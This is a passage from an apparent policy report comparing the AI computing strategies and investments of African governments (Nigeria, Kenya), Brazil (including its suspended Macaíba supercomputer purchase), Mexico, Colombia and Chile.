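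They intend to start with five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027. US$1 billion a year, divided equally among twenty countries, would give each US$50 million a year. In October 2026 a UNDP delegation visited the bank in Abidjan to move the initiative from launch to delivery. The UNDP reported no payments to projects at that point.

The initiative also isn't mainly about compute. The UNDP measures success by productivity, and its examples are finished services, such as spoken advice for farmers in their own languages and decision support in clinics. It says capital already exists for the "energy, data and skills" that AI needs, and computing power isn't on that list. Many of these services could run on models and machines abroad, so a country might benefit a great deal from the initiative and still have few GPUs of its own.

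The October 2026 partnership between the UNDP and GSMA deals more directly with access. Tanner, in *GSMA partners with UNDP to boost Africa’s AI ecosystem*, reports that the two will improve access to computing infrastructure for priority pilot projects through timbuktoo, a UNDP programme for innovators. It is too early to judge the results. Access for pilots would help teams that already have a project, and these teams are the most likely to have compute as their first constraint.

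Through timbuktoo, the UNDP is also promoting AI Compute Nodes. *Africa's AI Moment*, a UNDP paper, describes these as shared facilities where people can also learn and experiment, and which let countries work together without giving up national control. The UNDP adds that Africa currently imports most of the labour needed to install data centres, and it plans to train local technicians. These plans come closer to solving the universities' problem than any action listed in the Continental Strategy. The UNDP has also published a study of six computing installations that individual African countries host, so some machines are already in place. These are part of national efforts, and the African Union's actions do not include a continental computer.

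Some African developers use shared computers outside Africa. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* reports that Crane AI Labs ran a model on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, to process Luganda, a language of Uganda. It was the first African language-technology company to use a European high-performance computer. Cineca, the Italian consortium that operates Leonardo, is also one of UNDP's partners in the Africa Green Compute Coalition. In 2024 the African Union had described foreign computers as difficult for African researchers to use. Crane AI Labs was able to use one with a European partner, but African governments neither own nor control Leonardo.

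## What do African governments ask for in their own strategies?

The African Union leaves it to member states to buy computers or attract companies that will. Nigeria and Kenya both want more computing power at home, domestic chip manufacturing and less reliance on foreign suppliers, but they disagree about who should build the computing facilities. Kenya's government has promised specific facilities without settling how to pay for them. Nigeria's government promised national computing centres in 2024, but decided in 2026 to leave data centres to private investors.

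Two governments don't represent all of Africa, and others may choose a different mix. Egypt published a second edition of its strategy in 2025, and South Africa's policy was still a draft in 2026.

### Nigeria

Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy first released its *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) as a draft in August 2024. The current version came out in September 2025 and covers 2025 to 2029, according to *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. Techeconomy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026) reported in March 2026 that the strategy was ready for rollout but still needed final approval from the National Assembly.

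In the draft, the ministry counted six data centres in Nigeria, run by five operators, and concluded that they needed to be upgraded and expanded to support AI. It listed affordable access to high-performance computing as one of the country's weaknesses, along with unreliable electricity and telecommunications. It also cited an international index that ranked Nigeria 61st out of 62 countries for AI, but that index combines infrastructure with investment and innovation, so it is a poor measure of compute alone.

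The ministry proposed four remedies:

- national high-performance computing centres, open to researchers, start-ups and other businesses
- clusters of AI machines that run mainly on clean energy and take less than half their power from the national grid, so that households keep their supply
- tax breaks for companies that invest in AI data centres
- support for specialised chips and software, preferably made in Nigeria, to reduce "dependence on foreign technology"

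Nigeria's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), from the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, lists 151 contributors. At least 22 of them worked for Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Huawei, including seven for Huawei. Several of these foreign companies sell the cloud services and hardware that Nigeria hopes to depend on less. It is normal to consult such companies, though, and the list doesn't record what anyone argued for.

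In August 2026 Nigeria's government changed its approach to building data centres. The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which regulates the sector, published a plan to attract investors in cloud computing. The *National Cloud Investment Strategy* (2026) states that it is "not for Government to build and operate data centres". NITDA wants private companies, including foreign ones, to do that, and takes the deregulation of Nigerian telecommunications as its model.

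The government would act as a large and reliable customer. Federal bodies would choose cloud services over their own servers wherever possible and pool their orders, which would give investors some assurance of income. NITDA would also give investors an early written statement that a project fits Nigeria's rules. That statement does not guarantee government orders or access to foreign currency, and before they commit, investors often want to know that they can take their profits out of the country.

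NITDA expects most large data centres to need their own generators or a mix of power sources, because the grid isn't reliable enough. It also lists import duties on servers and cooling equipment, slow permits and a shortage of suitable sites as obstacles. The review of import duties is due only between 2027 and 2029.

The plan runs to 2032 but has no capacity target yet. NITDA committed to measuring Nigeria's data-centre capacity during 2026 and setting a target by the end of 2027. It will measure capacity in megawatts, the amount of power a site can use. This measure doesn't separate accelerators from ordinary servers, so Nigeria could meet the target and still be short of compute for AI.

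The government could still create a national computing centre under this approach by paying for research machines and putting them in a private building. NITDA does not give a figure for one.

According to the law firm Templars, the government released a separate cloud policy on 17 August 2026 that offers incentives to investors and will pool federal orders through Galaxy Backbone, the state's network and cloud company. The policy requires only defined categories of sensitive data to stay in the country. The president had not yet approved the provisions on sovereignty when the rest took effect.

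### What Nigeria has so far

The state has very little AI computing capacity of its own. The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), the government's AI research centre, uses capacity on Galaxy Backbone. NCAIR lists 100 virtual processors, 100 gigabytes of memory and 100 terabytes of storage, but no GPUs. One modern server can provide as much processing. The 32-billion-weight model from the earlier cost example would just fit in the memory, at 64 gigabytes, but would run very slowly, and adapting it there would be impractical. The figures are undated, so the centre may have more capacity by now.

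Even so, Nigeria has an open language model, N-ATLaS, which covers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. Its developers presumably trained it on someone else's hardware. With that kind of access, a country can evidently produce a useful model before it has a national computing centre.

Private investment is far larger. In a review of the strategy's first two years, NCAIR (2026) reported commitments of more than $1.85 billion to infrastructure and investment. The list includes a $22 million data centre in Lagos by the American company Equinix, the first phase of a $235 million data centre by the telecommunications company MTN, and a $7.5 million fund for AI projects. Those three items total about $265 million, or a seventh of the commitments. NCAIR gives no price for the largest site on the list, a 100-megawatt AI campus that Kasi Cloud has launched in Lekki, near Lagos.

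Committed capacity is not yet running, and data center campuses are seldom full when they open. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the rate at Colossus, Kasi Cloud's 100 megawatts could power about 67,000 accelerators, while about 800 would meet Africa's documented training needs. Kasi Cloud could therefore change what Nigerian developers can rent without filling the site with GPUs. The number it installs and the price it charges matter more.

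### Kenya

Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy writes in its *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) that the country's data centres and fibre connections are good enough for small-scale AI, but that its computing power is too limited for large-scale use, including large language models. It adds that unreliable networks, electricity and water make any AI service harder to run. The ministry sees Kenya's plentiful geothermal energy as an advantage for data centres.

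The ministry worries about two kinds of foreign dependence. One is Kenya's heavy reliance on data centres abroad, which the ministry fears could lead to a loss of control over important data, outside manipulation and threats to national security. Participants in the consultation repeatedly raised the same concern.

The other concerns hardware. The ministry notes that a few companies in developed economies dominate the supply of GPUs and AI chips, and that "export controls, high costs, or supply shortages" could restrict Kenya's access. Unlike the African Union, the ministry mentions export controls, but it treats them as one commercial obstacle among several. It proposes making chips in Kenya, not seeking an exemption or negotiating with the United States.

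Its plan for infrastructure includes these projects:

- three data centres able to run AI, within five years
- a national factory for AI chips, also within five years
- free cloud credits, access to data centres and development tools for 500 AI start-ups
- machines that can run models close to users, known as edge computing

The data centres must meet TIA-942, an American standard for things like power supply, cooling and cabling, which a building can meet with very few GPUs inside. The ministry doesn't specify how many accelerators the three sites would have or who would own them. It plans to measure how much of the computing capacity in government data centres has joined a shared AI cluster, which suggests it wants to pool what it already has.

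The chip factory is the least plausible item, given the cost of plants like TSMC's. A plant that made simpler chips or packaged imported ones would cost much less and could create jobs, another of the ministry's aims. But its products would not replace Nvidia's accelerators, and it would need imported machinery.

The cloud credits, by contrast, would be cheap. Ten attempts to adapt a 32-billion-weight model cost about $3,200 in the earlier example. Giving that much to each of 500 start-ups would cost $1.6 million. The ministry doesn't say how large the credits would be or which clouds would accept them. If start-ups spent them with Amazon or Microsoft, they would get access to GPUs quickly, but Kenya would rely even more on foreign data centres.

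The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* puts the cost of the whole strategy, including infrastructure, data, research and training, at Sh152 billion (about $1.18 billion), or $236 million a year over five years. The cloud credits in the example above would take about 0.14% of the total. The article reports that the government has not fully decided how to pay for the strategy. The ministry wants a national innovation fund to provide part of the public money and hopes to attract pension funds and foreign investors.

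Much of the money under discussion is foreign. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, have committed $1 billion to a programme that includes green infrastructure and local language models. In November 2025, the Emirates also announced a $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa, which Kenya would have to share with other countries. Michael Michie, a Kenyan technology executive, told The Standard that this money would help most if it paid for compute, cloud capacity and AI in public services. He wants Kenya to insist on local infrastructure, and on local control where needed.

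### The two plans side by side

| | Nigeria | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Current documents | AI strategy, 2025–2029; cloud investment strategy, August 2026 | AI strategy, 2025–2030 |
| Shortage | Affordable high-performance computing; reliable power and telecommunications | Computing power for large-scale AI; reliable power, water and networks |
| Foreign dependence seen as a risk | Foreign technology and servers | Foreign data centres, concentrated GPU supply, export controls |
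| Public machines | National computing centres in the 2024 draft; no state-built data centres in the 2026 cloud strategy | Three AI data centres, owner unspecified; pooled government capacity |
| Help for users | Access to the national centres | Free cloud credits for 500 start-ups |
| Help for investors | Tax breaks and pooled government orders | Partnerships with the state and special economic zones |
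| Regional role | Hub for West Africa | Gateway to East and Central Africa |
| Budget | No sum for building in the cloud strategy | About $1.18 billion for the whole AI strategy, not fully financed |
| Main deadlines | Capacity target by end of 2027; regional hub by 2032 | Data centres and chip factory by 2030 |
| In place or committed | A very small state AI system; over $1.85 billion in commitments | Existing data centres; $1 billion Microsoft–G42 commitment |

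Kenya's ministry puts more weight on ownership and self-sufficiency and Nigeria's agency more on investment, but they differ less in practice. Kenya's ministry lists reliance on foreign funding as a weakness, yet it counts the data centres and laboratories of Microsoft, Google, Meta, Huawei and Nvidia among the country's strengths, and Germany and the European Union paid for its strategy. Nigeria's agency wants to reduce reliance on foreign servers, partly by using foreign capital. An Equinix-owned data centre in Lagos would serve that aim if the goal is to keep data in Nigeria, but would help less if the goal is Nigerian control.

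Timing may explain some of the difference. Nigeria also promised public computing centres in its AI strategy, then turned to private builders in a plan for investors. Kenya published its list of facilities in March 2025 and could well make the same change once it has to fund them.

Each approach also attracts different customers. When Nigerian ministries move payrolls and identity records to the cloud, they create demand for ordinary servers and storage. NITDA describes wide use of AI services as something for the future, so an investor who builds for those ministries has little reason to buy GPUs. Kenya's credits would go directly to firms that need GPUs, but 500 start-ups would not keep three data centres busy, so Kenya would need other customers too.

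The rules on data also conflict. Kenya wants stricter requirements to keep data in the country, which would bring business to local data centres but could stop a hospital from using GPUs abroad before Kenya has enough of its own. It also wants East African countries to harmonise their data laws so that information can move lawfully between them. Nigeria's narrower rule leaves more researchers free to use foreign machines. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, a November 2026 paper by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, argues that African governments still pay too little attention to how much AI policy and data policy depend on each other.

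Both governments address safety but give it less attention. Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments agreed to work together on the risks of AI. Kenya plans a national AI risk and safety institute, safety audits and eventually an AI law. None of the projects in Kenya's governance plan sets a compute threshold or requires permission for large training runs.

### Presidents take up compute

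On 12 May 2026, African leaders met in Nairobi for the Africa Forward Summit, where AI was a central subject. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) describes a shift in governments' AI discussions, from ethics, digital literacy and support for start-ups a few years earlier to cloud infrastructure, control over data, regional computing capacity and models for local languages by 2026.

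Ministries were asking for computing infrastructure before the summit. Nigeria's asked for national computing centres in 2024, and Kenya's asked for three data centres in 2025. By the summit, presidents had taken up the subject too, which could matter a good deal. NITDA lists nine constraints on data centres in Nigeria, and the bodies that would have to remove them include the power ministry, the customs service, the central bank and the state governments. A communications ministry can't give orders to any of these bodies, but a president can at least press the federal ones to act.

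Regional capacity is harder, because someone has to host it. Kenya's ministry presents the country as the gateway to East and Central Africa and wants it to be the continent's leading AI hub. Three months after the Nairobi summit, NITDA published its plan to make Nigeria "Africa's premier hub" for cloud infrastructure. There may be room for both, since a company in Accra would get faster responses from Lagos than from Nairobi. But a government that hopes to sell computing power to its neighbours has less reason to pay for a shared machine in one of their capitals.

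## What does Brazil's plan promise, and what has it delivered?

Brazil's government gave most projects in its plan a cost, a source of money and a deadline, so its progress is easier to check than Kenya's or Nigeria's. More than two years later, it has no contract for the best-known project, a supercomputer meant to be among the five most powerful in the world. The government began the purchase in August 2026, and the foundation in charge suspended it at the end of October.

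### Where the R$23 billion goes

The first public version of the plan is a set of slides, Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), prepared for a meeting of Brazil's science council the day before Lula received the plan. The plan totals R$23.03 billion (about $4 billion at the time), with R$13.79 billion for innovation in companies and R$5.79 billion for infrastructure and development. The rest is R$1.76 billion for public services, R$1.15 billion for education and training, R$435 million for 31 quick projects, and R$103 million for regulation and governance.

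Credit makes up R$12.72 billion of the plan, more than half the total. It comes mainly from BNDES, the national development bank, and Finep, the federal agency that finances innovation. About nine-tenths of the credit is for two projects: R$9.1 billion for at least 500 AI projects in industry, and R$2.3 billion for data centres that run on renewable energy. The government can't make companies borrow, so the plan's total is partly a forecast of demand for loans. Even if companies borrowed the full amount, the whole plan would cost less over five years than the $7 billion of hardware in Colossus.

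Projects that would add computing capacity are spread over three of the plan's five main areas.

| Action | Target | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI supercomputer | Santos Dumont among the world's five most powerful within five years | R$1.8 billion |
| 2. Regional supercomputing centres | More capacity at five centres within two years | R$125 million |
| 3. Fast connections | Links between all supercomputing centres by 2028 | R$52.4 million |
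| 4. Equipment for research institutions | 25 projects in five years | R$250 million |
| 5. Chips and supercomputer parts | Accelerators within two years, two complete racks within three | R$765 million |
| 6. Sharing with other developing countries | 30 joint projects by 2028 | R$50 million |
| 27. Sovereign cloud | Classified data in a government cloud by 2027 | R$1 billion |
| 41. National data centres | Left to the lenders | R$2.3 billion |

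These eight actions total R$6.34 billion, a little over a quarter of the plan. The sixth would let researchers in Africa, the Caribbean and the rest of Latin America use Brazilian machines. A team in Maputo might find that attractive because it could work in Portuguese with engineers who already build models in the language. But the action gets only 0.2% of the money, and it depends on Brazil having spare computing power.

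### What the plan means by sovereignty

Technological and data sovereignty is one of the plan's ten principles, but officials use "sovereignty" to mean different things. For language models, it means training on Brazilian data so that the results reflect the country's language and culture. For chips, it means overcoming dependence on foreign suppliers of critical components, which would require Brazilian design or production. For cloud computing, it means that public bodies run the service.

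The sovereign cloud would be a private or shared cloud that only government bodies or state-owned companies manage. Serpro and a second federal data-processing company, Dataprev, would provide the R$1 billion for the cloud, and the government would move its classified data to it by 2027. This would keep the data away from foreign cloud companies, but Serpro and Dataprev would still depend on imported accelerators. The definition doesn't restrict who makes the chips or writes the software, so a cloud full of Nvidia servers would qualify. In April 2025 the government marked the action as under review.

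Officials also included American products. Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's list of promising AI projects in Brazil includes four that involve OpenAI. Among them are support for education start-ups, access to ChatGPT in poor neighbourhoods of Rio de Janeiro, and monitoring of the Amazon. Those projects already existed, but one of the plan's own quick projects uses GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. Caixa Econômica Federal, a state-owned bank, would spend R$1.76 million on Copilot for its programmers.

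This is consistent with the sovereign cloud if the aim is to keep classified data and some core skills under Brazilian control. It would be hard to reconcile with a goal of doing without foreign suppliers entirely, but the plan sets no such goal.

The final version of June 2025 kept the main promises. IIA-LNCC's *Final Version* (2025), a notice from the AI institute at the national scientific computing laboratory, repeats the R$23 billion total and the aim of a top-five supercomputer. It also lists avoiding dependence on foreign technologies among the plan's main features. The ministry's warning about "technological curtailment measures" appears in the final text but has no equivalent in the 2024 slides. Officials may have become more worried about being cut off, or they may have had more room to explain their reasoning in a full document.

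### A study of the plan's priorities

Johansson Neto, Farias da Costa and Gaspar asked how far the money would support AI sovereignty, which they defined as a country's capacity to understand and develop AI systems while keeping control of them. Their article, *Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) of 2024*, appeared in the *African Journal of Information and Communication* in December 2024.

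They used the researcher Belli's list of eight components of AI sovereignty. They assigned each of the plan's 54 structural actions, which are its longer-term projects, to the component closest to the action's main purpose, then added up the budgets.

| Component | Planned money | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | R$11.3 billion | 46% |
| Data | R$4.8 billion | 20% |
| Computing capacity | R$4.8 billion | 20% |
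| Education | R$2.8 billion | 11% |
| Electricity | R$500 million | 2% |
| Cybersecurity | R$185 million | 1% |
| Internet access | None | 0% |
| Regulation | None | 0% |

The shares are approximate because the amounts add up to R$24.4 billion, while Johansson Neto and colleagues give R$22.5 billion as the total for the 54 actions. The categories also involve judgement. The researchers found no action with regulation at its core, although the government set aside R$103 million for an area devoted to regulation and governance.

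Algorithms lead almost entirely because of one item, the R$9.1 billion in loans for industrial AI projects. Without it, algorithms would have R$2.2 billion, less than half as much as either data or computing capacity. The ranking without the loans is probably a better guide to what the government itself intends to build.

Johansson Neto and colleagues conclude that spending on algorithms can't by itself change Brazil's dependence on foreign technology. Most of that money will probably go to established industries, which will need computing power, connections and security to use it well. They expect more from the supercomputer and a Portuguese language model, which could eventually reduce reliance on foreign systems. They doubt that the cybersecurity budget is enough.

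These conclusions about what the government meant to prioritise are reasonable. But the method counts spending on imported accelerators and on Brazilian chip design equally as computing capacity, so it can't show how much control the money would give Brazil. Control became the main difficulty once the government tried to buy a machine.

### From Santos Dumont to Macaíba

Under the 2024 plan, the government would upgrade Santos Dumont, the supercomputer at the national scientific computing laboratory (LNCC) in Petrópolis, to rank among the top five on the TOP500 list by mid-2029. The current version is too slow to rank in the top hundred.

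On 20 August 2026 Lula announced a new AI supercomputer. *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (Vilela, 2026) reports that the government chose a science park in Macaíba, near the north-eastern city of Natal, and expected to pay just over R$1 billion. The park is linked to the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, but the LNCC would stay in charge of the technical work.

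The same announcement included a partnership with a large Chinese company and, beyond the supercomputer, more than R$1.3 billion for advanced computing and chip development, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026). The government had not yet chosen a supplier for the Macaíba machine. If an American company won that contract and the Chinese partner also provided equipment, it would be harder for either country's government to cut Brazil off completely. But Brazil's engineers might have to maintain two sets of software, and each government could still restrict upgrades to its own country's equipment.

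The *Termo de Referência* (2026) from FACC, the foundation handling the purchase for the LNCC, sets the conditions for the Macaíba machine. Officials of both organizations signed it the day before Lula's announcement. They estimated the price at R$959 million (roughly $175 million), about half of what the plan had set aside for a top-five computer.

The site can supply the machine with 3 megawatts. That would power about 2,000 accelerators at roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the rate at Colossus. It would power fewer if the supplier offers newer chips that draw more power. If the machine were as efficient as Petrobras's Harpia, it would reach roughly 110 petaflop/s on the TOP500's test. That would make it faster than Harpia but only a twentieth as fast as the leading Chinese machine, and far from the top five.

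FACC doesn't ask for a place in the top five. It judges bids largely on MLPerf, a set of industry tests that measure how quickly a machine trains and runs language models, but sets no minimum result for the training and inference tests. Support for the 64-bit arithmetic that the TOP500 test relies on is desirable but not compulsory. These are sensible choices for a machine that will mostly run AI. They also mean that the goal of a top-five place, which the ministry repeated in June 2025, had no influence on the specifications of the machine it tried to buy fourteen months later.

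FACC's software requirements include support for advanced research towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. A later line includes the abbreviation for artificial superintelligence, the kind of AI that the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent. This wording could attract attention from people who want limits on compute, but it follows a popular classification of AI that runs from simple reactive systems to "self-aware" ones, so it's poor evidence that Brazil intends to build a superintelligence. The main uses FACC describes are Portuguese language models, public services and research.

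### Control after delivery

FACC gives dependence on foreign computing as one reason for the purchase, because it raises costs and limits how much capacity Brazilians can get. Several of its conditions would give the buyer control over the machine once it is running:

- The supplier may not send data about users or their work to outside servers without permission.
- The buyer must approve every remote update.
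- The buyer gets a permanent licence for the software that the machine needs to operate.
- Users must be able to move models trained on the machine to other companies' hardware, and a supplier that can't offer this is disqualified.

The supplier must also train 40 engineers for at least 320 hours and provide 1,200 hours a year of mentoring from its senior researchers and engineers. A separate programme would train 1,000 Brazilian specialists in three years.

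With these terms, Brazil could keep using the machine if the supplier lost interest or the supplier's government banned further sales. Repairs would be harder. The manufacturer must promise parts for at least five years, but a contract with a company can't oblige a foreign government to allow their export. FACC's terms don't cover export licences, so it's unclear who would bear the loss if a government refused one.

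FACC accepts any make of accelerator that meets its requirements. However, much of the software it names for running them is Nvidia's, including CUDA, the tools most AI developers use to program Nvidia chips. A bidder with different chips may offer equivalent software but must prove it works equally well, or face disqualification. A Chinese supplier could pass this test, but Nvidia's partners would have much less to prove.

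### What local assembly would buy

The original rules gave technical quality 70% of the final score and price 30%. Queiroz (2026), in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, reports that a correction kept the technical share, cut price to 10% and gave the remaining 20% to national production. With every component marked out of 100, the calculation changed from

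0.70 × technical + 0.30 × price

to

0.70 × technical + 0.20 × national production + 0.10 × price.

The cheapest acceptable bid gets 100 for price, and the others get less in proportion.

Suppose one bidder assembles its servers in Brazil and gets full marks for national production, while another imports them and gets none. The importer starts 20 points behind and can't close the gap by charging less, because price is worth at most 10 points. If both charge the same, the importer needs a technical score about 29 points higher (20 ÷ 0.70) to tie. This assumes that bidders get either full marks or none for national production. Queiroz notes that the correction doesn't clearly explain how to convert a company's certificates into a mark.

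To earn the points, a company must show that its servers are made under the Basic Production Process, a set of manufacturing steps that the federal government requires companies to carry out in Brazil. Queiroz points out that a server can qualify even if foreign companies design the accelerators and make many of the components.

Local assembly would still create jobs and give Brazilian technicians practice in building and testing large AI servers. A company with a factory in the country might also repair faults faster, and would have more to lose if it neglected a public customer. But if the United States stopped exports, a Brazilian factory that fitted Nvidia chips into servers would soon run out of chips. A stock of spare accelerators would offer better protection, but FACC doesn't require one beyond the parts needed for warranty repairs.

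The preference could also weaken price competition and, because the budget is fixed, reduce the number of accelerators Brazil can buy. If each one cost 10% more, Brazil would get about 9% fewer. The foundation has barred companies from bidding as a consortium, so a Brazilian assembler couldn't share the contract with the foreign manufacturer whose chips it used and would have to take responsibility for the whole system.

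Skills and technical documents would probably do more for Brazil's independence than assembly, but they count for very little in the scoring. In FACC's original table, mentoring makes up 5% of the technical score, or 3.5 points of the final 100. FACC also hopes that suppliers will share the designs of at least two earlier generations of servers, so that Brazilian engineers can learn to combine accelerators from different makers. It offers extra points for this under the eighth criterion, but the eighth criterion in the table is delivery time, so a company that shared its designs might get no extra points unless someone corrects the table.

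### Computing power before the machine arrives

The LNCC wants to start training models before the building work in Macaíba is finished. FACC therefore asked the supplier to provide at least 5% of the machine's capacity within 90 days of signing the contract, and to keep it available until the full system is ready.

Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, reports that the correction doubled this period to 180 days. The correction also allowed the supplier to provide the capacity remotely, from a cloud, its own premises or a partner's. The documents do not clearly require these machines to be in Brazil.

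If the full system has about 2,000 accelerators, 5% would be 100. In a year, they could supply 876,000 GPU-hours, enough for more than 5,000 runs like the earlier language-model example, which took 160 GPU-hours. That would be very useful to Brazilian researchers wherever the chips were. But FACC intends this capacity for strategic language models, so Brazil could train its first models under the contract on a foreign company's computers abroad, even though the contract is meant to reduce foreign dependence. The government could prevent this by requiring the computers to be in Brazil, though that might exclude some suppliers or delay the start.

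### The suspension and the election

The foundation planned to receive bids on 8 October 2026, then moved the date to 4 November. On 29 October it cancelled that session and decided to combine the technical requirements into a single corrected text. Once it publishes the new version, companies will again have 35 working days to prepare bids. By early November the foundation had given no new date, and Queiroz expects the choice of supplier to slip into 2027.

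The documents did need work, because a company preparing a bid of almost R$1 billion could not be sure how the foundation would judge it. A correction had cut the weight of price to 10%, but the original rules still contained a formula that gave it 30%. One document required a financial guarantee of 10% of the contract and another required 5%, a difference of nearly R$48 million. Suppliers had up to 520 days to deliver, but lost all their points for speed after 360.

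Politics also made the purchase uncertain until the presidential run-off on 25 October. Before the vote, Queiroz wrote that Flávio Bolsonaro had not explained in his programme what would happen to the purchase if he won. Bidders might therefore have raised their prices to cover the risk of cancellation. Lula's re-election makes the project more likely to continue, since he announced it. But the foundation suspended the purchase four days after the run-off, so the election result didn't resolve the technical problems.

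The money is also fairly secure, though not guaranteed. Finep's agreement with the foundation provides R$960 million from the national science and technology fund and runs until August 2030. FACC would pay a third of the price when it signs the contract, a third after final acceptance and the rest a year later. If Finep ended its support for any reason, the payments would stop.

The timetable leaves little room for another long delay. If FACC signed a contract on 1 July 2027 and the supplier took the full 520 days, the machine would arrive in early December 2028, the last month of the plan. If installation and tests then took a few months, the last payment would be due in the spring of 2030, only months before the funding agreement expires.

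Other deadlines have already passed. The 2024 plan called for a complete set of Brazilian AI software within a year and Brazilian accelerators within two. In August 2026, a month after the second deadline, FACC was still asking suppliers to help develop the software, and the government was announcing new money for chip development.

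## What do other Latin American strategies say about compute?

The governments of Mexico, Colombia, Chile and Argentina all want better computing infrastructure, but they differ on who should own it. Mexico plans to buy a public supercomputer, while Argentina offers tax breaks to foreign companies that build data centres there. Chile also wants to attract foreign companies, but wants them to reserve some capacity for its researchers. Colombia has a modest budget for AI as a whole. In late 2026, Mexico's machine and Argentina's largest projects were still plans.

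### Mexico

Mexico's President Claudia Sheinbaum announced a supercomputer called Coatlicue in November 2025. Vanguardia's *Coatlicue* (2026) puts its budget at 6 billion pesos, about $325 million at the exchange rate of November 2026. That is nearly twice what Brazil expects to pay for its machine in Macaíba.

Mexican officials describe the country's compute shortage by comparing supercomputers. Vazquez (2026) reports in *Coatlicue ya tiene casa* that Mexico's largest machine reaches 2 petaflop/s and that the planned Coatlicue should reach 314. Jorge Luis Pérez, who coordinates infrastructure at the government's digital agency, said that the next-fastest machine in Latin America has about a fifth of Coatlicue's speed. Petrobras's Harpia has almost a quarter, if both machines' figures refer to the TOP500's test. One of them may instead be a theoretical peak, which manufacturers often quote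 but no machine reaches in practice.

If Coatlicue were as efficient as Harpia, it would need 8 or 9 megawatts, about three times the supply at Macaíba. Pérez's agency is working with the state electricity company and the grid operator to secure the power.

AI developers would have to share the Coatlicue supercomputer with large government users. Almomento's *El IPN Zacatenco será la sede operativa de la Supercomputadora Coatlicue* (2026) lists the weather service, the tax authority and the state oil company, Pemex, as users. The tax authority wants to search 41 billion invoices for signs of fraud, and the weather service wants to improve its forecasts with more than 76 years of data. Officials also promise time for university research and Mexican AI models, but it is unclear how much.

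*Instalan Supercomputadora Coatlicue en Zacatenco del IPN* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that officials presented Coatlicue as a way to strengthen technological sovereignty when they set up its technical committee in June 2026. Here sovereignty mainly means that the state owns the computer and decides who uses it. Mexico will still have to import the accelerators, and it relies on a supercomputing centre in Barcelona for technical help.

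Also in June, Radio Red's *Arranca proyecto de la supercomputadora “Coatlicue”* reported that work would start in August and take about two years. In early October, Pérez said the project was still in the soil-study and permit stage. Even if Coatlicue opens in August 2028, leading AI supercomputers will by then be about 13 times as fast as they were when Sheinbaum announced the project, assuming they keep improving at the pace Epoch AI measured.

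*México apuesta por el supercómputo y la IA* (Toribio, 2026) reports that Mexican universities, public research centres and the federal government formed a national cluster for high-performance computing and AI in June. The project is less ambitious than Coatlicue, but if members share their existing machines, it could help researchers at universities without GPUs before Coatlicue is ready.

### Colombia

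Colombia's National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES) approved an AI policy, CONPES 4144, in February 2025. CONPES (2025) concludes that the country has little capacity to research, develop and adopt AI. Data and infrastructure together form one of the policy's six areas for action, so computing power is one shortage among several, as it is for the African Union. Digital Watch's *Colombia’s national AI policy* lists the other shortages as research, governance, talent and access to data.

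Colombia's government has set aside 479 billion pesos, or about $116 million, for 106 actions up to 2030, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. That averages a little over $1 million per action. The whole budget would cover about a third of Coatlicue's cost, so Colombia can't build a comparable machine, but it could rent a useful amount of compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, $10 million would buy 5 million hours, or roughly 570 GPUs running continuously for a year.

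### Chile

Chile came first in the 2023 Latin American AI Index, which the country's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) produces. CENIA prepared the 2024 edition with ECLAC, the United Nations economic commission for the region. That edition placed Chile, Brazil and Uruguay in the leading group, and Argentina, Colombia and Mexico in the one below.

The updated AI policy from Chile's science ministry, *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025), cites CENIA's finding that Chile has the fastest internet in Latin America but lacks "sovereign" high-performance computing for AI. To address this shortage, the policy seeks to encourage private, public and mixed investment, based on Chile's comparative advantages.

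The ministry gives no sum for this and leaves the details to an action plan. At the policy's launch in May 2024, the government promised 177 actions, 100 of them before President Gabriel Boric left office, according to Marca Chile's *Minister of Science presents new Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024).

Chile's main academic supercomputer, Guacolda-Leftraru, is small, and several universities share it. La Región Hoy puts its speed at 266 teraflop/s, about a fiftieth of Santos Dumont's in Brazil, though the figure is undated. The science ministry's (MinCiencia's) *National Data Centers Plan* says that the country's academic and research institutions lack the infrastructure to train advanced AI models.

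In November 2024 Chile's development agency, Corfo, invited bids to run a national AI supercomputing facility. UNCTAD's *Investment Policy Monitor* describes support of up to $7 million, covering at most 80% of the cost. TVR reports that the resulting centre has almost $10 million in public and private money, and that its founders were still forming the non-profit company that would buy the equipment.

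$10 million would buy 250 of Nvidia's most powerful chips at $40,000 each, leaving nothing for servers, cooling or staff. That would still be a big improvement for Chilean researchers, but it is small relative to the problem described by the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry. Mediabanco reported that at the launch of the call, she quoted an industry saying that whoever doesn't compute doesn't compete.

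The other approach depends on foreign companies. Chile had 198 megawatts of data centres when the ministry published its plan in December 2024, up from at most 35 in 2013. The ministry had identified 30 new projects up to 2028, worth $4.1 billion, with $2.9 billion of that already under way. It expected the industry to triple in five years. BNamericas' *Chile launches 2024-30 national datacenter plan* reports that Boric wanted Chile to become an exporter of digital services.

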